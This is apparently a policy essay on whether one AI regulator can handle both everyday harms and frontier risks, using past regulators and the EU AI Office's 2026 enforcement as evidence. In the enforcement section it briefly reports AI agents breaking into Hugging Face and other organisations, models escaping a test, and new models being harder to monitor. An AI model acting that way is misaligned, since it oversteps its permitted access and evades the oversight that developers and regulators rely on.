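The data have other limits. The scores came from George W. Bush's administration, and agencies with a conservative reputation did much better. A difference in reputation as large as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with a gap of about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing functions. Carrigan controlled for reputation, but he could not control for everything that leads Congress to give an agency several jobs, and some agencies with several jobs may have harder problems. The scores also measure routine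 performance, and an agency could meet its annual goals for years but still miss the warning signs of a disaster.

Carrigan did not count an agency as mixed if it ran two regulatory programmes and did no other work. An AI agency that only enforced discrimination rules and safeguards on frontier models would therefore belong with the agencies that only regulated, which had the highest average, 63.3. So the 9.5-point penalty for mixed agencies is not evidence that combining two regulatory missions is harmful, though only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, too few to prove that it is harmless.

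Carrigan (2018) found in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. For example, the US Social Security Administration worked well while its main job was to pay pensions. In the 1970s it also had to judge disability claims, which put its staff in conflict with members of the public who had previously supported them. Similarly, Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and critics blamed that arrangement after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011.

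This conflict would arise in a combined AI agency if it also had a promotional mandate, a duty to help the industry grow. The two AI missions would not create the conflict by themselves, because a consumer lawyer and an evaluator of frontier models both want the developer to take more care.

### The oil regulator that the US split and then reassembled

The Minerals Management Service is the usual example of a regulator ruined by conflicting missions. It leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected money from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

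The presidential commission on the spill agreed with him. It found that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and lacked the resources and expertise to make drilling safe (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Co-chair Bob Graham said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). The other co-chair, William Reilly, thought Salazar's reform did not go far enough. He wanted a safety director with a fixed term, who could better resist political and economic pressure (KUNC, 2011).

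Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that the structure caused the failure, partly because of how MMS began. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey collected oil royalties through 11 regional offices. Its scientists paid little attention to the task, and a government commission found that the country was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Interior Department created MMS to stop one mission from being neglected in favor of another. It put the revenue staff in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors near the Gulf, and the two groups stayed apart for as long as the agency existed.

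This separation makes it hard to believe that revenue collectors distracted the safety inspectors. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), which summarises a seminar by Carrigan, reports that MMS's notorious scandals mostly involved the revenue unit. Employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex with the companies' staff. The two groups also had trouble sharing production data. Carrigan argued that, if anything, regulation was hindering tax collection.

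The people who leased the seabed, however, worked closely with those who regulated drilling. Carrigan accepts that this allowed development to take priority over safety, but he thinks this happened mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil. His best evidence is a count of congressional hearings at which officials from MMS or its successors testified.

| Period | All hearings | Hearings that dealt with offshore regulation |
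|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 |

The only hearing between 1996 and 2009 was mostly about drilling on land. Congress's auditors also paid little attention to the offshore programme. From 1986 to 2009 they wrote 34 reports on MMS's revenue collection, 7 on its offshore work and 8 on both. According to ARCUS, the commission found that the agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling.

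Before the 2010 Gulf spill, politicians had little reason to worry, based on experience. US offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in total over the previous 35 years, and the Gulf spill released more than 40 times that amount. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Public alarm after the spill soon faded. In May 2010, Gallup found that people who put the environment ahead of energy production outnumbered those who put energy first by 16 percentage points. By the following March, those who put energy first led by 9 points.

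Carrigan's argument is strong on revenue collection and weaker on leasing. Political pressure and a bad structure could both have contributed. An independent safety director might have warned publicly that inspectors were falling behind, while one who also had to sell leases had a reason to keep quiet. But the independent director would have answered to the same Congress, which held one relevant hearing in 14 years.

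The break-up changed too little to settle the question. The revenue unit moved out quickly and almost intact. Leasing and safety officially became separate bureaus in October 2011, but officials identified 49 ways the two bureaus still depended on each other. They kept a shared computer system and the same New Orleans office, where staff could still "walk down the hall" to consult former colleagues. New rules on well design and blowout preventers came at about the same time, as did a request for a budget more than a third larger than originally planned, so any improvement in safety could have come from these rather than from the break-up.

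In July 2026 the government reunited the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives duplicated managers and computer systems as reasons. It also says that reviews of the disaster blamed mainly operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" within MMS. Company errors did lead to the blowout, but the presidential commission also criticised the agency's conflicting missions. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by the environmental campaign group NRDC, objected to the merger on those grounds. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that some former investigators warned of weaker oversight.

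The order leaves revenue collection in its own office to avoid conflicts of interest. But if Carrigan is right about how MMS worked, the revenue staff had never worked closely with the rest of the agency, and the order recombines leasing and safety, the two functions whose goals were most likely to conflict.

### The Financial Services Authority

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which gained its full powers in 2001, had two missions, both protective. Conduct regulation dealt with how financial companies treated their customers, including whether they sold people unsuitable products. Prudential regulation dealt with whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses and enough ready money to pay what they owed. Bad sales practices hurt customers every week. Large banks rarely failed, but when one did, it could damage the whole economy.

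The first big failure was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing. When markets stopped lending to it in 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised the bank. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held only eight meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, while the five largest retail banks averaged 43 each in 2007 alone. Northern Rock would normally have received less attention because it was smaller, but the difference is still large.

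*FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the auditors also found other work had "squeezed out" the basics of prudential supervision. The department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 staff in four years. In a statement republished by Mondo Visione, the FSA's board promised better supervision but reaffirmed its basic approach. At that point the FSA treated the problem mainly as a failure to do its job properly.

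Royal Bank of Scotland failed seven months later, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent a collapse. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is much more critical of the regulator's approach. Adair Turner, the agency's chairman, wrote in the foreword that it had treated the safety of banks as less important than fair treatment of their customers. He also wrote that making one agency responsible for both had created a danger that "attention would switch away from prudential issues in periods of apparent calm".

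Few regulators have described crowding out in their own agency as plainly as the FSA did. It happened even though the FSA had no duty to promote the industry and nobody disputed that banks should behave better. But governments pressed the FSA to regulate with a "light touch" so that London could compete, and in 2005 its chairman assured the Prime Minister that it used only a fraction of the staff and money that US regulators devoted to banks of similar size.

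Turner's other explanations make it hard to tell how much the regulator's structure mattered. International capital rules were far too weak, and a regulator with no conduct mission would have applied the same ones. Under the stricter definition regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS had a capital ratio of about 2% at the end of 2007, when the new rules would have required at least 9.5% in normal conditions. More intensive supervision did not guarantee safety either. US officials were working inside the investment bank Lehman Brothers and still did not stop it from using accounting tricks to hide debt.

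The FSA did not clearly succeed at its conduct mission. Throughout its early years, banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance that many of them did not need or could not use, and later paid more than £38 billion in compensation. An agency can favour one mission and still do it badly, which fits Carrigan's finding that mixed agencies scored about equally poorly on both kinds of work.

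In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority. Turner expected a purely prudential body to stay alert even when everyone else thought banks were safe. Taxpayers did not have to rescue another large British bank in the following decade, but higher capital requirements, introduced at about the same time, are probably much of the reason. In 2023 Parliament gave both regulators a secondary objective to support growth and the industry's international competitiveness. This revived the pressure that had led to "light touch" regulation, and splitting the regulator offers little protection against that pressure.

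### The Health and Safety Executive

Another British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has handled both everyday and disaster risks since 1975. It deals with common dangers at work, such as falls and harmful dust, and with sites where one accident could kill hundreds of people. In its early decades, these sites included both chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

The government even gave HSE more disaster-prevention work to solve a problem like the one at MMS. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both offshore safety and oil production. After a public inquiry, ministers moved offshore safety to HSE in 1991 so that platform inspectors would no longer work for the department trying to increase oil production. KUNC reports that the US spill commission later found that Britain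 and Norway had stricter rules and a better safety record than the US.

Everyday safety seems to have lost more than disaster prevention when HSE's budget was cut. HSE charges the operators of many major-hazard sites for its inspectors' time, but it relies more on general government funding for ordinary workplaces. After 2010, ministers cut that funding by about 35%, told HSE to carry out a third fewer routine inspections, and wanted the rest focused on more dangerous industries. This was partly a deliberate choice about risk, so it does not prove that money was diverted from everyday safety to disaster prevention. It does show that separate funding can protect disaster work inside a shared agency, and that everyday work may then bear most of a cut.

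HSE stopped regulating nuclear safety in 2014, when the Office for Nuclear Regulation became an independent public body. A government review had found that the nuclear inspectorate struggled to recruit and keep specialists on civil service pay, just as Britain was planning new reactors. Independence gave the regulator more control over hiring. An AI regulator could have the same trouble hiring evaluators, even if its leaders gave both missions equal attention.

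The new body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, handles both disasters and everyday accidents. It enforces ordinary health and safety law at Britain's 36 licensed nuclear sites, so it deals with falls from scaffolding as well as reactor faults. It also works with HSE and the environmental regulators on other major-accident hazards at those sites. The government had divided the work by industry, so one specialist regulator remained responsible for most of what could go wrong at a nuclear site.

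After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the government set up the Building Safety Regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and gave it control over construction work on high-rise residential buildings. Developers soon complained of long waits for approval. The regulator left HSE on 27 January 2026 to become a standalone body. The UK government's *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026) credits HSE's expertise with getting the regulator started.

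Ministers moved building safety mainly to combine it with related work elsewhere. The Grenfell inquiry had criticised the fragmented oversight of construction, and the UK government's *Single Construction Regulator to ensure standards across sector* sets out plans for one body to cover buildings, products and professions. Ministers took the mission out of one joint agency to put it in another, and had not found that accidents at work were crowding out fire safety. It is too early to judge the result, though the regulator's chair said it had begun handling applications faster before the move.

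### FEMA before and after Hurricane Katrina

A shocking event can quickly change an agency's priorities, as happened at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA coordinates federal help after disasters of all kinds and helps states prepare for them. In March 2003, it and other agencies moved into the new Department of Homeland Security.

FEMA's work on natural disasters soon had to compete with the Department of Homeland Security's work on terrorism. In 2005, Congress's auditors found that almost three quarters of the department's grant money for police, firefighters and other emergency workers went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. The department had taken over some of FEMA's grant programmes, and its secretary planned to move the rest of FEMA's preparedness work elsewhere. In 2004, officials rehearsed for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans, but FEMA postponed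 some of the follow-up for lack of money.

When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, the levees in New Orleans failed, well over 1,000 people died, and thousands waited days without enough food or water. The Department of Homeland Security's focus on terrorism was only one of the causes. Army engineers had designed weak flood defences, city and state officials began the evacuation late, and FEMA's director had little experience of emergencies. But in just two years the department had weakened the link between preparing for hurricanes and responding to them.

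The Coast Guard is a useful comparison because it joined the same department as FEMA at the same time. It rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina and received wide praise. The law that created the department barred the secretary from substantially reducing the Coast Guard's non-security missions, while FEMA had no protection as strong. The comparison is far from perfect because the Coast Guard had its own boats, aircraft and trained crews, whereas FEMA mostly coordinated other people's work.

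Congress gave FEMA similar protection in 2006. It kept the agency within the Department of Homeland Security but returned its preparedness work and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. The head of FEMA had to have experience in emergency management and could advise the President directly. These rules ring-fenced FEMA while still letting it call on the rest of the department.

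FEMA's results since then have been mixed. It responded faster to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when it also had an experienced leader. In 2017 it ran short of staff and supplies when Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico soon after two other major storms. E&E News reported in May 2026 that FEMA was shorthanded at the start of the hurricane season. A law that stops a department from giving away an agency's functions does not by itself ensure that the agency has enough people to perform them.

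### Consumer protection at the US bank regulators

Before 2010, several US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had the same two missions as the FSA. They checked whether banks were sound and enforced laws that protected borrowers. Their supervisors, unlike the FSA's, generally saw soundness as their main job.

Consumer protection suffered. In 1994 Congress gave the Fed power to ban unfair and deceptive practices in mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the market had collapsed. In 2004 the Comptroller's office exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory lending. Many of the worst loans came from lenders that federal bank supervisors did not routinely inspect, so better enforcement at banks would have solved only part of the problem.

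Consumer protection, which bank supervisors had neglected, turned out to matter for their favoured mission of keeping banks sound. Mortgages that borrowers could not repay ruined families, but they also ended up in securities owned by banks around the world. When borrowers defaulted, some of the institutions that supervisors had been trying to keep sound collapsed. Better consumer protection could have given supervisors an early warning if their agencies had treated borrowers' complaints as information about the safety of banks.

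Congress used two remedies in 2010. It created a vice chairman at the Fed to raise the status of bank supervision, and it moved most consumer protection from the Fed and other regulators to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Carrigan notes that the bureau was formally part of the Fed but had its own head, appointed by the President, and that its only mandate was to protect consumers. Its money came from the Fed rather than from annual votes in Congress, which was meant to shield it from political pressure.

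The bureau had only one mission and pursued it hard. By early 2025 it had obtained roughly $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers. Some of that might have happened anyway, since the crisis had made politicians more eager to punish banks, but the old regulators had never been as ambitious.

The second Trump administration then tried to dismantle most of the bureau. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, closed the headquarters and told staff to stop almost all work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a court blocked the dismissals. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Fed by almost half. The administration later argued that the Fed had no profits from which it could legally fund the bureau. A judge rejected that argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested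 $145 million to keep the bureau running.

The CFPB's independence from other bank regulators had protected consumer work from colleagues with different priorities, but it also let opponents halt most federal consumer protection in finance without disrupting the supervision of banks' soundness. A hostile government could also have neglected this work inside the Fed, perhaps with less publicity. Because the CFPB was a separate body with duties set by law, employees and consumer groups could at least identify what had stopped and ask a court to restore it.

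### Which cases resemble AI oversight

The FSA is the closest match. It restrained the same companies for both of its missions, one dealing with frequent harm to customers and the other with a rare disaster, and its leaders admitted that the agency had given the rare disaster too little attention in quiet years. An AI agency might find this mistake harder to avoid. Bank supervisors had centuries of crises to study and could measure a bank's capital, even if they set the requirement too low. Nobody has an equally dependable measure of how close a frontier model is to contributing to a catastrophe.

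The US bank regulators are almost as close a parallel to a combined AI agency as the FSA, and they show that an agency can neglect its everyday mission instead. The FSA's leaders assumed that markets were stable and worried more about customers. Their US counterparts came from institutions that had supervised banks for generations and treated consumers as secondary. An AI agency that grew out of a safety institute might therefore neglect discrimination.

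The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) offers the best evidence that a shared agency can last. Its major-hazard inspectors have specialist skills and often dedicated income, so they do not depend entirely on the budget for ordinary inspections. But HSE can identify dangerous sites in advance and judge them against long-established engineering standards. A frontier model might seem harmless until someone finds a new way to use it, and companies can change it much faster than they can rebuild a chemical plant.

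FEMA's work is less like AI oversight because it mostly responds to disasters and does not regulate the companies that might cause them. Its experience is more relevant to the rush of staff and money that could follow a first major AI catastrophe. MMS is the weakest match for an agency with only the two AI missions, because its most serious conflict was between encouraging an industry and restraining it. It would be a closer match if the government also told the AI agency to attract investment or help domestic developers compete.

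## How the EU AI Office divides its work

The EU's AI Office already combines these duties. It regulates general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, oversees some of the everyday harms that chatbots cause, and helps European companies develop and use AI.

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is politically responsible for it. According to the Commission's web page *European AI Office*, the Office has six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

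Two of the Office's six units regulate. The AI Safety unit examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Regulation and Compliance unit deals with the Act more generally, so it probably handles most of the Office's work on present-day harms. Judging by their names, the other four units (Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, AI in Health and Life Science) seem to work on research and promotion.

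The Office's promotional mandate is broad. Its stated tasks include improving the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, and it supports a strategy to get more European businesses, especially small ones, to use AI. It may also run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The conflict of interest is less direct than at the Minerals Management Service because most frontier developers are American, while the Office mainly promotes European firms. The French developer Mistral is an exception, since the Office has reasons both to restrain it and to want it to succeed.

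### The independent office that Parliament's negotiators wanted

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. In 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, suggested replacing the board with an AI Office that had its own legal personality, funding and staff. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook* describes the proposed office as independent and accountable to Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. It would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities. It would also have settled serious disagreements about which of them should handle a cross-border case, within three months. Conservative members of Parliament had already objected to the cost of an AI agency.

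The final Act kept the board and most national enforcement, but gave the Commission sole power over general-purpose models. The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to exercise that power. The Office can therefore do things that Benifei and Tudorache's coordinating body could not have done, such as evaluate a frontier model. However, it has no legal identity of its own and depends on the Commission for money and staff.

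Independence would have given the regulator some distance from a commissioner who also wants European AI companies to grow. But the head of an independent office with both safety missions would still have had to decide how many people should work on each.

### Who enforces what

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained software that produces text, images or decisions, and a system is a product that people use. For example, GPT-6 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

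| What the rules apply to | Who enforces the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | The model behind a chatbot |
| Systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions | ChatGPT |
| Systems inside very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office, alongside the team that enforces the Digital Services Act | A chatbot on a social network |
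| Most other systems, including most high-risk ones | National authorities | A hiring tool built on another company's model |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | A translation tool at the Commission |

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. Even the Office's work on frontier models therefore extends beyond catastrophic risks.

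*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the Office has over model developers. It can first demand documents. If the documents leave questions unresolved, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

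### What the Digital Omnibus gave the Office

The Act already let the Office monitor systems built on their provider's own model. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, made the Office the only enforcer for the providers of these systems. The law also covers systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and it added systems inside very large platforms and search engines. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the Office's new powers applied from 2 August.

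National authorities still oversee some AI systems that a company built on its own model. These include systems in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. National authorities also oversee certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

The AI Office and national authorities share oversight of AI hiring tools. If OpenAI sold a tool for ranking job applicants that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If a small German company sold a tool that ran on OpenAI's model, a German authority would supervise the German company. In both cases, an unrelated employer that used the tool would answer to a national authority. A rejected applicant's complaint about OpenAI's tool could therefore involve both the AI Office and a national authority.

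Few makers of specialised software train their own general-purpose models, so national authorities will probably still handle most cases of algorithmic discrimination. But the Office now oversees the most popular chatbots, including complaints about deception, unlabelled deepfakes and sexual images.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the law, described the amendments as technical and offered no formal impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for this amendment, because the Commission could have compared central enforcement with national enforcement, or with a separate body for chatbots with its own budget.

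Governments also gave the Office more freedom to choose its cases. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an early draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but national governments changed this so that the Office could choose whether to investigate. The final law keeps this change. A national authority with good grounds for suspecting a company can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. Its leaders therefore have much of the freedom that the director had in the example with 100 staff.

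Some of the Office's powers over systems go further than its powers over models. In a case about a chatbot, its officials may enter the provider's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The three powers over models that Christoph describes include no right of entry. The Office can also recover the cost of its work on systems from companies that break the rules. Both differences could make chatbot cases more attractive to managers who are short of money and evidence.

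Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, with a maximum of ten years. This would make cases less likely to expire because of a staff shortage.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers general tools that foreseeably produce such images if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

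Who enforces the Act depends on who built the system, because the Office alone enforces every obligation under the Act for the systems it oversees. The Office would act against a frontier developer whose own chatbot altered photographs to make people appear undressed. A national authority would act against a small app that ran on another company's model, as most of the apps the ban is named after probably do. National authorities also deal with most businesses that use a system to make such images, and criminal law may apply.

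The Office is clearly responsible for supervising the chatbot Grok, because Grok's developer trained the underlying model and Grok is part of X, a very large platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened a case over Grok's sexualised images under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, which did not yet have an explicit ban on such images.

The nudification ban gives the Office a present-day harm to act against, with many identifiable victims and strong political support for enforcement. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for neglecting a model's systemic risks. If the Office's leaders wanted a visible success, a nudification case would be easier to explain than a case about a weakness in a developer's plans for preventing loss of control.

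### The overlap with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for users and society. A separate team in DG CONNECT enforces it. For AI inside such a platform, the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards if the system may have breached the AI Act, and the DSA team can ask the AI Office for an opinion, for example on whether a feature is illegal under that Act.

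This could save the AI Office some work, because the DSA team is larger and has more experience of investigations. But under the Omnibus, officials can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company that expects a fine has little reason to agree. Officials may therefore have to request the same documents twice, which would undo some of the work saved by sharing a department.

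The rules allow more sharing inside the AI Office, where staff may use information from a chatbot investigation for any purpose under the AI Act. The compliance unit could, for example, pass complaints about automated scam calls to the safety unit.

ChatGPT is an awkward case under the AI Act and the DSA, and Böswald examined it in a 2026 study for the think tank interface. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI developed both the chatbot and the model behind it. ChatGPT can also search the web, and in 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature, far above the DSA's threshold for designation. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice about self-harm, the compliance unit could check whether the chatbot met the AI Act's rules for systems, and the safety unit could ask whether the model was at fault. The DSA team could also ask how the service protects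 children if ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. All three teams work in one department, but OpenAI might still have to explain the same failure several times.

### Staff and money

Published figures for the Office's staff seem to conflict, partly because they cover different units at different times. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a total for 2025. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports newer figures that Virkkunen gave in a reply to a member of Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and Politis give figures from around the time the new powers took effect.

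| When | Staff | Part of the Office | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than 125 | All | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | All | Pisonero Hernández |
| 2026, before August | More than 40 | Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit | Stan |
| About 30 July 2026 | 71 | Safety and compliance units | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 more posts | Safety and compliance units | Politis |

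The only real conflict is over the size of the safety unit. A few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have counted some who are not in Stan's figure, such as staff on loan or recruits who had not yet started. On either figure, the compliance unit has 30 to 35 people, so the two regulatory units are about the same size. Together they make up roughly half the Office.

With the 2027 posts, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. The policy group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Both figures are judgements made without knowing how many cases the Office will face. But a unit of about 40 would be small even for supervising a handful of frontier developers, because each releases several models a year.

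In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the sandbox and the work the Omnibus transferred to the Office would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other work inside the Commission. That left 38 to recruit, close to the 40 or so posts planned for 2027. These may not be the same posts, and the final law differs from the proposal. Still, the new recruits might do little more than cover the new work on systems, leaving the supervision of frontier models about as thinly staffed as before.

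The 15 redeployed staff matter more for crowding out. If they all came from the two regulatory units, those units would lose about a fifth of their people to the new tasks. If they came from the Office's promotional units or from elsewhere in DG CONNECT, neither safety mission would lose staff. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office as a whole, subject to the normal budget process, but it does not reserve any for frontier models or for present-day harms.

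Transformer puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the UK's safety institute started with. The figure covers the whole Office, so it does not show how much goes to overseeing present-day harms and how much to catastrophic risks.

The AI Office also struggles to hire technical staff, and pay is only part of the reason. Transformer reports that recent job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces pressure to balance nationalities. In 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although it had recruited some well-known researchers. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor,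 as scientific adviser.

These obstacles probably hurt work on catastrophic risk more than work on present-day harms. The Office can find good lawyers in Brussels, but few Europeans can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them have moved to London or the US. The safety unit could therefore fall behind even if it had as many posts as the compliance unit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

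The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Virkkunen described the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts appears to be too late.

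The AI Office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data.

Only a few companies make models with systemic risk, so safety questions will always go to fewer recipients. The Office had also been talking to some frontier developers for months. For both reasons, these numbers are not evidence that copyright came first. The requests do show that the Office's staff could start work on both subjects within three weeks of getting their powers.

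That summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

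The Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

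Companies do not report every incident to the Office. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Four months of enforcement had produced questions and a public warning, but no fine or recall.

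That is not unusually slow. Christoph recalls that when the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months, and its early cases led to no fines in the first year. An investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic in December would come at about the same stage. The danger is that a developer may have replaced a frontier model before the Office finishes studying the answers.

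### Incidents before release

The Office may also lack clear authority over the incidents it is asking about. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. It exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a developer is testing a model it has not yet sold and the model attacks another company, it is unclear which rule applies, because the developer planned a closed test but the attack affected a real system.

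Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The Commission takes a wider view, maintaining that developers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until they retire it. Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, also thinks the Office has the powers it needs.

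The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better. Some of the most serious dangers arise while a developer is still testing a model, and the developer can hardly assess whether the model might escape human control if the duty to do so begins only on the day of sale. There is also less doubt if the company was running a further test on a model already on sale, because it would clearly have had duties for that model. But a court could still find that the Act's wording does not cover a model that never reached the market.

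The available remedies fit such incidents badly in any case, since the Office cannot recall a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer could also announce that it had shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit suggests that the Office should clarify what else it can demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem. Such an order would address the danger directly, though a developer might challenge it in court if the model was unreleased.

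This uncertainty could shift work towards present-day harms even if nobody intended it. A manager with few lawyers might reasonably prefer a case about a chatbot on sale to the public, where the Office's authority is clear, to one about a laboratory test, where its authority is open to dispute.

### Crowding out, or too few people?

So far there is little sign that either safety mission has taken staff from the other. The two regulatory units are about the same size. The safety unit has 36 staff, compared with an earlier figure of more than 40, but the difference is too small to prove that anyone moved. The unfilled posts, slow hiring and planned expansion are stronger evidence of a general staff shortage.

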